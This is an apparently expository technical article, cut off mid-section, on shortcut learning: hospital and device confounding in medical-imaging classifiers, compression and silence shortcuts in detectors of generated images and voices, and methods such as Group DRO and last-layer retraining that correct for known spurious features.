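They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept those from Indiana for the external test. No patient's X-rays appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

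| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from only one hospital did worse on X-rays from the other. Their results at Indiana are less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

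The network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients. Strangely, it scored 0.931 when Zech and colleagues combined the same patients into one test.

### How the hospital raises the score

In a pooled test, most pairs used to calculate the AUC contain one patient from each hospital. The shares below are based on the counts in the full collection. The last column is for a rule that scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the X-ray.

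| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Hospital-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | Wrong |

If a is the share of pneumonia patients who come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other patients who do, the rule's AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

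Here a is 0.91 and b is 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set and got 0.861. If both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, a and b would be equal and the rule would be no better than chance.

To reach 0.931 with these shares and its results within each hospital, the network must have ordered about 98 per cent or more of the pairs in the first row correctly. The pooled test therefore mostly measured whether the network gave Mount Sinai patients higher scores.

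Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for all but 14 of 30,450 X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It made strong use of the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, almost three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

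Training on both hospitals did no visible harm at Indiana, where that network had the highest AUC of the three. The danger was that a developer would expect the AUC of 0.931 to hold at a new hospital. With its threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases at Indiana, the network would have raised a false alarm for 77 per cent of patients there without pneumonia.

### Changing the balance of disease

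To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets from the same two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5 per cent of all patients in each set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The hospital-only column is calculated with the formula above.

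| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap in disease rates widened, the network did better in the pooled test and worse at Indiana. The two scores agreed only when the rates were equal. The rise in the pooled test is well established, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because the 95 per cent intervals for the highest and lowest figures (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap, although the order is as expected in every row.

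### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic there were few public X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Several teams took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. This makes a equal to 1 and b equal to 0 in the formula above, so a network that recognises the source has a perfect AUC without learning anything about the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. They reproduced it to see what networks would learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, which a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, with the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. Their second came from one region of Spain, with negative X-rays from a single hospital in Valencia (PadChest) and positive ones from several hospitals in the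 regional system (BIMCV-COVID-19+).

Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second, which presumably means half of the AUC's margin above 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer, but networks trained on it also did much worse on the first. The two Spanish sources covered different periods, and X-ray methods may have changed between them.

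A drop like this can have other causes. Positive X-rays in journals usually show obvious disease, while a Spanish patient could have a positive laboratory test and a normal-looking X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Simpler networks did no better.

To find the cues, they made heatmaps and then edited the X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-or-right markers, arrows from the journal figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. In one pair of X-rays, moving the marker from the positive image to the negative one multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping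 or moving random patches of the same size had much less effect.

The networks could probably have learned real signs of COVID-19 as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones. It clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but also changed the markers and the borders.

Other work on COVID-19 X-rays fits this account. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* compared detectors with radiologists on several collections. The detectors did best on collections that had supplied some of their training images, and they beat the radiologists there. A detector could do this by recognising which collection an image came from, without being better than a radiologist at judging the lungs.

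*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an open set assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three sets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. But DeGrave and colleagues saw a large drop in performance after pairing positive images from BIMCV with negative ones from PadChest. A set that passes this check can therefore still cause problems when developers combine it with another.

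DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used these detectors rarely or never, since hospitals mostly diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Two scanners of the same model

The Spanish images suggest that collecting every image in one region is not enough, and using one model of scanner may not be enough either. Photoacoustic imaging can show blood and its oxygen level by sending laser pulses into the body and recording the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of one model and found differences between them, including streaks from faulty sensors, rings of electrical noise and unequal laser energy.

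They had calf images of 295 people from two of the machines, and about half of them had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. The researchers corrected the visible faults in five steps, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. Even with only a square of tissue 3 millimetres across, imaged at one wavelength, the AUC was 0.74. The traces must therefore be present in much of the image.

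Each machine had scanned similar numbers of ill and healthy people, so Bender and colleagues created a link between machine and illness by choosing which images to train on. They measured this link with the coefficient φ, whose size equals Cramér's V when both variables have two values. If half the people in the training set are ill and each machine supplies half the images, a φ of 0.5 means one machine scanned 75 per cent of the ill people and 25 per cent of the healthy ones.

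A network trained with no link between machine and disease was about equally accurate on every test set. One trained with a link of 0.5 did well only when the test set had a link at least as strong, and got steadily worse as the link weakened and then reversed. Bias was already visible at 0.25, where one machine would have scanned about 63 per cent of the ill people. One reason may be that the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. In G-AUDIT's terms, the corrections left the machine highly detectable, and balancing the two groups removed the machine's utility.

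The result may be weaker for identical machines, because the two machines that scanned patients were different versions of the model, one with the European CE mark and one without. But a single machine can cause the same problem if a team scans all its patients first and its healthy volunteers months later, because sensors wear out and software changes.

### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

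An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a network can use sex as a cue and keep its accuracy. The link with shoulder position also held in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They didn't measure that share directly, but their conclusion is plausible if half of the performance disappeared on the external test and cues like these explain some of what was left.

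Chest drains are a clearer case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to let the trapped air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that most of the collapsed-lung X-rays they studied showed such a drain. Those patients were already being treated and were in much less danger. The model performed far worse on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis, than its overall result suggested.

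An average can hide how often a network misses collapsed lungs that have no drain. In an invented example, 80 of 100 collapsed lungs have a drain. The network finds 76 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, or 84 per cent overall. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, it would find 40 per cent. Testing it on stored X-rays from another hospital would probably give about 84 per cent again, since doctors there also insert drains.

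Better labels solve part of the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive X-rays in the NIH collection were taken after treatment, so it repeats its main test on a set in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that the collapse is visible, but testers still need a separate label for drains.

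Even a dataset from many hospitals can contain a shortcut of this kind. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that marks where a surgeon can safely cut during keyhole gallbladder surgery and where cutting could injure the patient. Its dataset has 2,627 images from 136 institutions in 37 countries. But experienced surgeons everywhere keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so instrument position and lighting are spurious features that predict the label.

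Protserov and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the instruments by finding pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but little else had changed. They scored how closely the network's maps of safe and dangerous zones matched between the two frames, with 1 meaning an exact match. The score averaged 0.87 over 23 short clips and fell to 0.67 in the worst one. In the examples they show, the safe zone grew where the instrument was. They also simulated a brighter light within the predicted safe zone, and the network then marked as safe an average of 5 per cent of the area it had previously marked as dangerous.

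These figures measure consistency, not correctness, because the paired frames had no expert labels. An instrument also hides the tissue behind it, which could justify a change in the map. Still, training with instruments pasted at random positions raised the average to 0.91 and the lowest score to 0.77, and training with random bright spots cut the 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy on the ordinary test images barely changed, as Protserov and colleagues had expected, because those images contain the same shortcuts. The researchers haven't yet tested the network on operations by trainees, who are more likely to put an instrument in the wrong place.

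The drain, the instrument and the ink around a mole are all there because a doctor has already made a judgement. A model that relies on them can be accurate wherever doctors judge well, but still be of little use to a doctor who needs help with that judgement.

### Real differences between patients

Mount Sinai's high rate of pneumonia partly reflected sicker patients. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels were also looser than at the other two hospitals, because Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that recognises Mount Sinai's X-rays is therefore picking up differences in how sick the patients were and how the X-rays were labelled, as well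 as differences in equipment.

Using the hospital's disease rate isn't always a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill after an X-ray with appearance x are

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{well}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{ill})}{P(x\mid\text{well})}\times\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}$$

If a certain shadow is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, a patient who has the shadow has an 84 per cent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11 per cent chance at NIH. A network that accounts for the hospital will give better probabilities at both. At a third hospital, it may apply the pneumonia rate of whichever of the two has similar scans. A safer design would train the network on sites with equal pneumonia rates, so that it mostly learns how strongly signs in the scan indicate pneumonia, and let each hospital supply its own rate from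 its records.

DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se" but unexpected and not transparent. It can also mislead a doctor who already knows the patient's age and may count age twice.

Comparing patients within one hospital helps to separate differences in equipment from differences in patients, but both can still vary between departments. At Mount Sinai, 41.1 per cent of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8 per cent of those from the emergency department. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

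### Collecting and testing across sites

These studies suggest three rules for building a medical training set. The first is to collect every class at every site. The COVID-19 teams needed negative X-rays from the same hospitals, machines and months as the positive ones. Joseph Janizek, who led the study with DeGrave, told the Allen School that the techniques for weakening a milder link between source and disease do not work when the two match perfectly.

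The second rule is to balance disease rates within sites. A set that is half ill and half healthy overall can still have all its ill patients at one hospital. Balancing after collection wastes data. Lowering Mount Sinai's rate to NIH's 1.2 per cent, for example, would mean discarding about 98 per cent of its pneumonia X-rays, and raising NIH's rate to Mount Sinai's would mean discarding about 98 per cent of NIH's X-rays without pneumonia. Bender and colleagues warn that a smaller set can make predictions noisier. Planning the balance before collection wastes much less data, but the patients at each site may still differ in age or severity.

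The third is to hold out whole sites, as camera-trap researchers hold out whole cameras. Each site needs enough ill patients for a precise estimate. With 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana, the 95 per cent interval for the AUC of the best network there ran from 0.745 to 0.885, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many cases. Testers should also report each hospital separately, because pooling hospitals can inflate the score even for a network trained at only one of them. The network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but 0.862 on the two together.

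A lower score at a held-out site doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut, since the new site may have harder cases or different labels. The score can also be higher there, for example if doctors picked out only clear examples. To catch shortcuts that hospitals share, testers need to change the suspected cue, as DeGrave and Protserov did, or separately score patients who lack it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises scoring each relevant subset on its own, including by scanner, which is possible only if someone recorded the scanner. Hospitals would likewise have to record whether each X-ray shows a drain.

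## Detectors of generated images and voices: matching the real and fake examples

A detector of generated images has to distinguish photographs from pictures made by programs such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Its training set nearly always combines two sources, as the COVID-19 sets did, so any difference between the sources predicts the label. The photographs usually come from the web as compressed JPEG files in many sizes, while the generated images come straight from a program, often uncompressed and in one fixed size. The photographs and generated images may also show different subjects. Recordings of real and synthetic speech can differ in loudness or in the silence around the words.

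The core feature is the faint trace that a generator leaves in the pixels. Blurring the training images to weaken compression shortcuts would also weaken this trace. Stojnić and colleagues note that sensitivity to compression and camera traces partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting generated images.

### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a standard set that combines ImageNet photographs with about as many images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96. The generated images are in PNG, a format that loses no detail, and come in four sizes from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Five other collections had much the same difference in format.

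When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, detectors labelled many more of them "real", even at quality 95. Compression might have erased the generator's trace, so they also compressed real portraits, which have no such trace. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly labelled 80 per cent of the portraits when they were uncompressed, 95 per cent at quality 95 and 100 per cent at quality 60. It had clearly learned to treat compression as a sign of a real picture. Detectors also made more mistakes on photographs close in size to their generator's images.

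The researchers then removed both differences for the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and cropped everything to 450 pixels. This reduced each training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives the average accuracy across all eight generators.

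| Network | Original training set | Compression and size matched |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The detectors improved even though they were trained on less than a quarter of the data. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images became about 7 points less accurate on images from Wukong, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. The size shortcut had probably raised their earlier scores on Wukong.

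The overall gain is surprising, because format is linked to label in the same way in all eight parts of GenImage, so a compression shortcut should work across generators. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression marks. A detector may then learn to distinguish real marks from one generator's imitations, which helps little with another generator.

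Many developers compress training images at random to weaken the shortcut. This doesn't fully remove it, because the photographs end up compressed twice and the generated images only once.

### Matched pairs from the generator's decoder

Selecting photographs by size and quality discards most of the data and still leaves differences in subject and style. Making each fake from a real photograph is a more thorough method.

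It suits latent diffusion models, a common type of generator that includes Stable Diffusion. These have an encoder E, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder D, which turns such a grid back into pixels. To make a picture from a text prompt, the program starts with a grid of random numbers, removes the noise over many steps and decodes the result. Every generated picture therefore passes through the decoder. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, use only the encoder and decoder:

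1. Take a real image x at its original size.
2. Encode it and decode it at once, skipping the noise-removal steps:

$$x' = D(E(x))$$

3. Label x "real" and x′ "generated".
4. Put both in the same training batch, with the same crop and the same random alterations.
5. Train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart.

The two images look almost identical and have the same subject, size and shape, so the classifier has little to learn from except the decoder's trace.

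Sundara Rajan and colleagues made 179,257 pairs and compared their detector with an earlier one trained on the same photographs. The earlier detector's fakes were generated from captions at 256 by 256 pixels, so they were smaller on average than the photographs. As a result, that detector tended to label shrunken fakes "real" and enlarged photographs "generated". The table shows the share of images each detector classified correctly.

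| Test images | Fakes from captions | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Playground, a generator with a similar decoder | 82.1% | 99.5% |
| Playground, after compression, blur, resizing and colour changes | 24.3% | 76.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, a generator with a very different decoder | 3.2% | 25.9% |

Matching helped most when data was scarce. With only 1,000 real and 1,000 generated training images, the matched detector caught 80 per cent of fakes and the earlier one caught 47 per cent, at a threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms. With 100,000 of each, the matched detector caught 99.8 per cent and the earlier one 95.8 per cent.

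The subject of the training images mattered little. Sundara Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs, and paired each with its reconstruction. A detector trained on these pairs recognised at least 98 per cent of unaltered fakes from each of six types of generator, though it flagged about 15 per cent of real images as fake.

The pairs don't match perfectly. Some real images had traces of WebP, another compressed format, which the reconstructions did not fully reproduce. The detector learned to associate these traces with real images, so saving a fake as a WebP file could hide it. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) finds that real and synthetic images also differ in their frequencies, the balance of coarse and fine detail. It corrects the reconstruction's frequencies, then mixes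 the reconstruction's pixels with the original's.

The failure on FLUX.1-dev is a more serious limit. The model's grid holds 16 numbers at each point, while most versions of Stable Diffusion have 4, and its decoder leaves different traces. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method with two other autoencoders (encoder and decoder pairs) and again found that the detectors worked well on generators that shared their autoencoder but struggled with others.

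### Redrawing and editing the photographs

Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, run each photograph through the noise-removal steps as well. They use a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that redraws a marked part of a picture. With nothing marked, it redraws the whole picture with the same content, which leaves traces in coarse as well as fine detail.

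They also made fakes in which the generator replaced one object with another, and in some of these they restored the original background pixels. This gave six fakes for each of 51,517 photographs. Their detector, B-Free, is a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder that receives large crops without resizing. The table shows how different training fakes affected results on seven generators and on pictures from three social networks. Accuracy gives equal weight to real and generated images.

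| Fakes in the training set | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the photographs' captions | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Encoded and decoded only | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Encoded and decoded, plus edited objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
| Redrawn by the full generator | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Redrawn, plus edited objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Redrawn, plus more varied edits and stronger augmentation | 0.993 | 96.4% |

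Switching from captions to reconstructions raised accuracy by 19 points but hardly changed the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank fakes above photographs. If every photograph scores 0.1 and every fake scores 0.3, the AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 labels everything "real". The caption-trained detector could already rank most fakes above most photographs. Matching mainly moved the scores to the correct side of the threshold, which is what someone checking a single picture needs.

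Guillaro and colleagues credit the improvement to pairs that share the same content. But the caption-generated fakes also had roughly the same subjects as the photographs, and they gave the worst results. The closer match in layout and fine detail probably mattered more than the shared subjects.

### Thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024) took the opposite approach in *Community Forensics*, collecting 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators automatically from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and took about 400 images from each. The other 40 included commercial services and older designs.

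To separate the effect of variety from that of size, they trained each detector on 100,000 images and varied only the number of generators, from 3 to 3,333. Performance rose steadily and began to level off after about 1,000 generators. The downloaded generators all appear to be latent diffusion models, but adding more of them also improved detection of images from other types of generator.

The variety of generator types also mattered. A set of 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked generators of several types worked about as well as 1.9 million images from the thousands of similar generators, and combining the two sets worked better than either alone. The best detector was 89.2 per cent accurate on images from 21 generators missing from the training set. Park and Owens consider its error rate too high for many critical uses.

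They also found that pairing the generated images with the photographs whose captions had prompted them, rather than with other photographs, made little difference. They concluded that strict matching may matter less in a large set. However, their experiment tested only matching by subject. They saved nearly all the generated images as PNG files and kept the photographs in their original formats, so a detector could still have used compression to help separate the two. Random compression during training would have weakened that shortcut without removing it.

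### Combining matching and variety

Training on matched pairs of real and fake examples helps keep a detector from relying on spurious features tied to the label, such as the photographs' compression. But if all the pairs come from one decoder, the detector may miss the traces another decoder leaves. Using thousands of generators broadens coverage, though without matched pairs the detector may still rely on compression.

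Guillaro and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small scale by training the same network on their own set and on an existing set with images from four generators. Both versions had an AUC of 0.990, but accuracy was 95.2 per cent with their own set and 87.5 per cent with the existing one. Four generators are too few to show how training on images from thousands would compare.

Two later methods combine matching with a little variety. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that training on reconstructions exposes a detector to too few kinds of trace, and adds a second set of matched fakes made by an image-restoration network. *Align, Don't Blend* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses only two generators in its training set and reports the best overall results in a comparison where some rivals used more than 20. The paper attributes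 this result to how it supervises training rather than to the number of generators.

According to *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), other methods mix real and reconstructed patches within one picture and label each patch separately. None of these comparisons separately measures how much variety within matched data helps. Researchers could measure this by making the same number of pairs with 1, 10 and 100 different decoders. Downloading thousands of generators would not provide that many decoders, since many generators are adaptations of Stable Diffusion and probably share a decoder.

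### Tests on generators from 2025 and 2026

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. They matched each generated image with a real one on a similar subject and saved all the images as JPEGs. None of the 15 detectors tested as released exceeded 55.4 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent, and most labelled nearly every image "real".

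Retraining on 12,660 images from the new collection raised the accuracy of these detectors to between 55 and 87.1 per cent. A new detector that Ding and colleagues designed and trained on the same images reached 88.5 per cent. But the training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors would work on images from other generators.

Compressing the generated images may have caused some of the failures, as it did with GenImage, by removing a shortcut or by damaging the generators' traces. Testing the same images uncompressed would show how much of the failure is due to the new generators.

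Ding and colleagues did not test B-Free or the detectors from Sundara Rajan and from Park and Owens, so their results don't show how well those detectors would perform on these images. When Guillaro and colleagues tested B-Free in 2024, it was 98.9 per cent accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3 per cent on FLUX, which were among the latest generators at the time. They expect it to fail on any future generator that makes images in a completely different way.

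Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, built a detector on DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. The detector reached an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators not represented in its training set. They chose when to stop training by testing on a separately collected set, which worked better than using held-out images from the training collection. The AUC doesn't show how often the detector would be right at a fixed threshold.

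### Silence in recorded speech

ASVspoof is a series of competitions for detecting synthetic and converted voices. In its 2019 data, real recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than fake ones. Text-to-speech systems usually don't produce these silences, because their developers trim them from the training recordings.

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake voices from a single number, the length of the silence before the first word. Its equal error rate was 15.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This means that, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the network rejected 15.1 per cent of real voices and accepted the same share of fake ones.

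They then trimmed the silence from the recordings used by full detectors. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 competition, rose from 3.6 to 15.5 per cent when they trained it on trimmed recordings. The error rate of another network, trained with the silence intact, rose from 7.4 to 35.3 per cent when they trimmed only the test recordings.

These increases may overstate the effect of the silence's length, because silence in a real recording also contains room noise and microphone traces that a synthesiser may fail to imitate, and trimming removes this legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend giving real and fake recordings similar amounts of silence instead of removing it.

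The 2021 competition added a hidden test track with all the non-speech removed. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) separated the effect of silence at the ends of recordings from that of pauses between words, using a score on which lower is better and 1 means the detector is useless. Removing only the pauses raised the score slightly, to 0.471, while removing only the silence at the ends raised it to 0.908. The hidden track exposed the shortcut, but it remained in the main tests, where Müller and colleagues' one-number network still had error rates of 17 to 20 per cent.

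Trimming silence can also create a new link between silence and the label. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) trims the ends of recordings, but keeps a file whole if less than half a second would remain. At the strictest setting, this rule exempted 4.7 per cent of real recordings and 1.8 per cent of fake ones in the In-the-Wild collection, so a larger share of the real recordings kept the silence at their ends.

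## Correcting for a known shortcut: methods compared

Matching the real and fake examples, as the makers of the better detectors did, removes a shortcut before training. Developers often learn of the shortcut after training, when they can't easily change the collection. Corrections at that stage differ mainly in what the developer has to supply, which may be group labels for every image, group labels for a few hundred, or a person to judge altered pictures. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider range of methods.

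### Making the groups equal

If every training image has a group label, a developer can directly remove the correlation between the spurious feature and the class label. One way is to discard images at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Another is to keep all the images but sample them so that each group appears equally often during training.

In Waterbirds, discarding leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Resampling keeps every image, but the network sees each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, and a large network can memorise those 56 images. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found that this kind of balancing was competitive with much more elaborate methods on worst-group accuracy.

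### Group DRO

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) comes from the same paper as Waterbirds. It also needs a group label for every training image, but replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, because a different group may be worst at the next. The algorithm instead gives each group g a weight q_g and repeats three steps:

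1. Measure the loss of each group.
2. Increase the weights of groups with high losses, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Here η controls how fast the weights change. With η = 1 and some invented losses, one step looks like this:

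| Group | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 25% | 9.2% |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 25% | 18.4% |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 25% | 11.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 25% | 61.2% |

Waterbirds on land now carry 61 per cent of the weight, compared with 1.2 per cent in ordinary training. With η = 0.01, their weight would rise only from 25.0 to 25.3 per cent, and the shift would build up over many steps.

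Sagawa and colleagues found that training on the group with the highest loss fails in large networks. Once a network fits every training image, the losses for all four groups are close to zero and no group stands out, although the network still does badly on new images of waterbirds on land. They solved this by stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters, which keeps the network from memorising the whole training set. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

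"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" also tests adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, because small groups usually generalise worse. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land and 0.02 for landbirds on land.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting, which needs group labels for only part of the data:

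1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take labelled images that were not in its training set, and discard some until all groups are equal.
3. Freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on this balanced set.

The two-input model from the Waterbirds section shows why this can work. After ten steps of ordinary training, its weight was 1.92 on the background and 0.53 on the bird, and its error was 0.12 on the majority photographs and 0.86 on the exceptions. On a balanced set, half the photographs are exceptions, so the next step changes the background weight by 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.86) = −0.37. The bird weight grows by 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.10, three times as fast as before.

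Retraining only the last layer leaves the encoder unchanged. If it works, the encoder must already have represented the bird, and the main fault was that the last layer gave too much weight to the background. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which networks learned the core feature alongside the shortcut. But networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds have usually been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many categories of bird. Their bird features may come from that pretraining, so a network trained from scratch on a biased set may have fewer useful features for retraining to recover.

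### Methods that need fewer group labels

Just Train Twice uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels. A developer trains a model briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and gives those images extra weight when training a second model. If the first model follows the background rule, it misclassifies the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. The majority group in each class is about 19 times as large as the minority, so counting each exception 19 times makes the two groups almost exactly equal.

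The method is sensitive to when the mistakes are collected. After 300 passes, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained made no mistakes on the training set, which would have left nothing to reweight. The mistakes also include mislabelled pictures and birds that are hard to see. In practice, developers choose the settings using a validation set that has group labels.

Pruning removes examples instead of giving them more weight. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) report that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a small share of the images that contain the spurious feature, so removing a small part of the training set can break it. The damaging images are those in which the core feature is hard to learn, such as a duck half hidden in reeds. This is consistent with *Mind the Tail*, where choosing difficult images lowered worst-group accuracy even when the groups were equal. But a waterbird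 on land is also hard for a model that relies on water, so pruning every hard image from a set like Waterbirds would also remove the exceptions to the correlation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use several encoders to find the exceptions. Their method, CHORD, needs no group labels at all:

1. Represent each image with the model's own encoder and with others, such as CLIP and DINO.
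2. In each representation, compute the mean of every class, and mark an image as an outlier if it lies closer to another class's mean than to its own.
3. Return to the model's own representation and rescale its numbers to shrink the difference between outliers and other images of the same class.
4. Keep the outliers that are now closest to the mean of their own class, since these probably contradicted the shortcut.
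5. Retrain the last layer on batches in which half the images come from these outliers and half from the majority.

Suppose an encoder represents a waterbird on land as (1, −3), where the first number describes the bird and the second describes the background. If the class means are (1, 2.7) for waterbirds and (−1, −2.7) for landbirds, the image is much closer to the landbird mean. If the second number then shrinks to a tenth of its value and the class means move to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the image lies at (1, −0.3), which is closer to the waterbird mean.

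The extra encoders seem to help. On a hair-colour task, Li and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 89.1 per cent with the extra encoders' suggestions, 84.3 per cent with only the model's own encoder, and 75.3 per cent with random suggestions.

### Suppressing a direction in the representation

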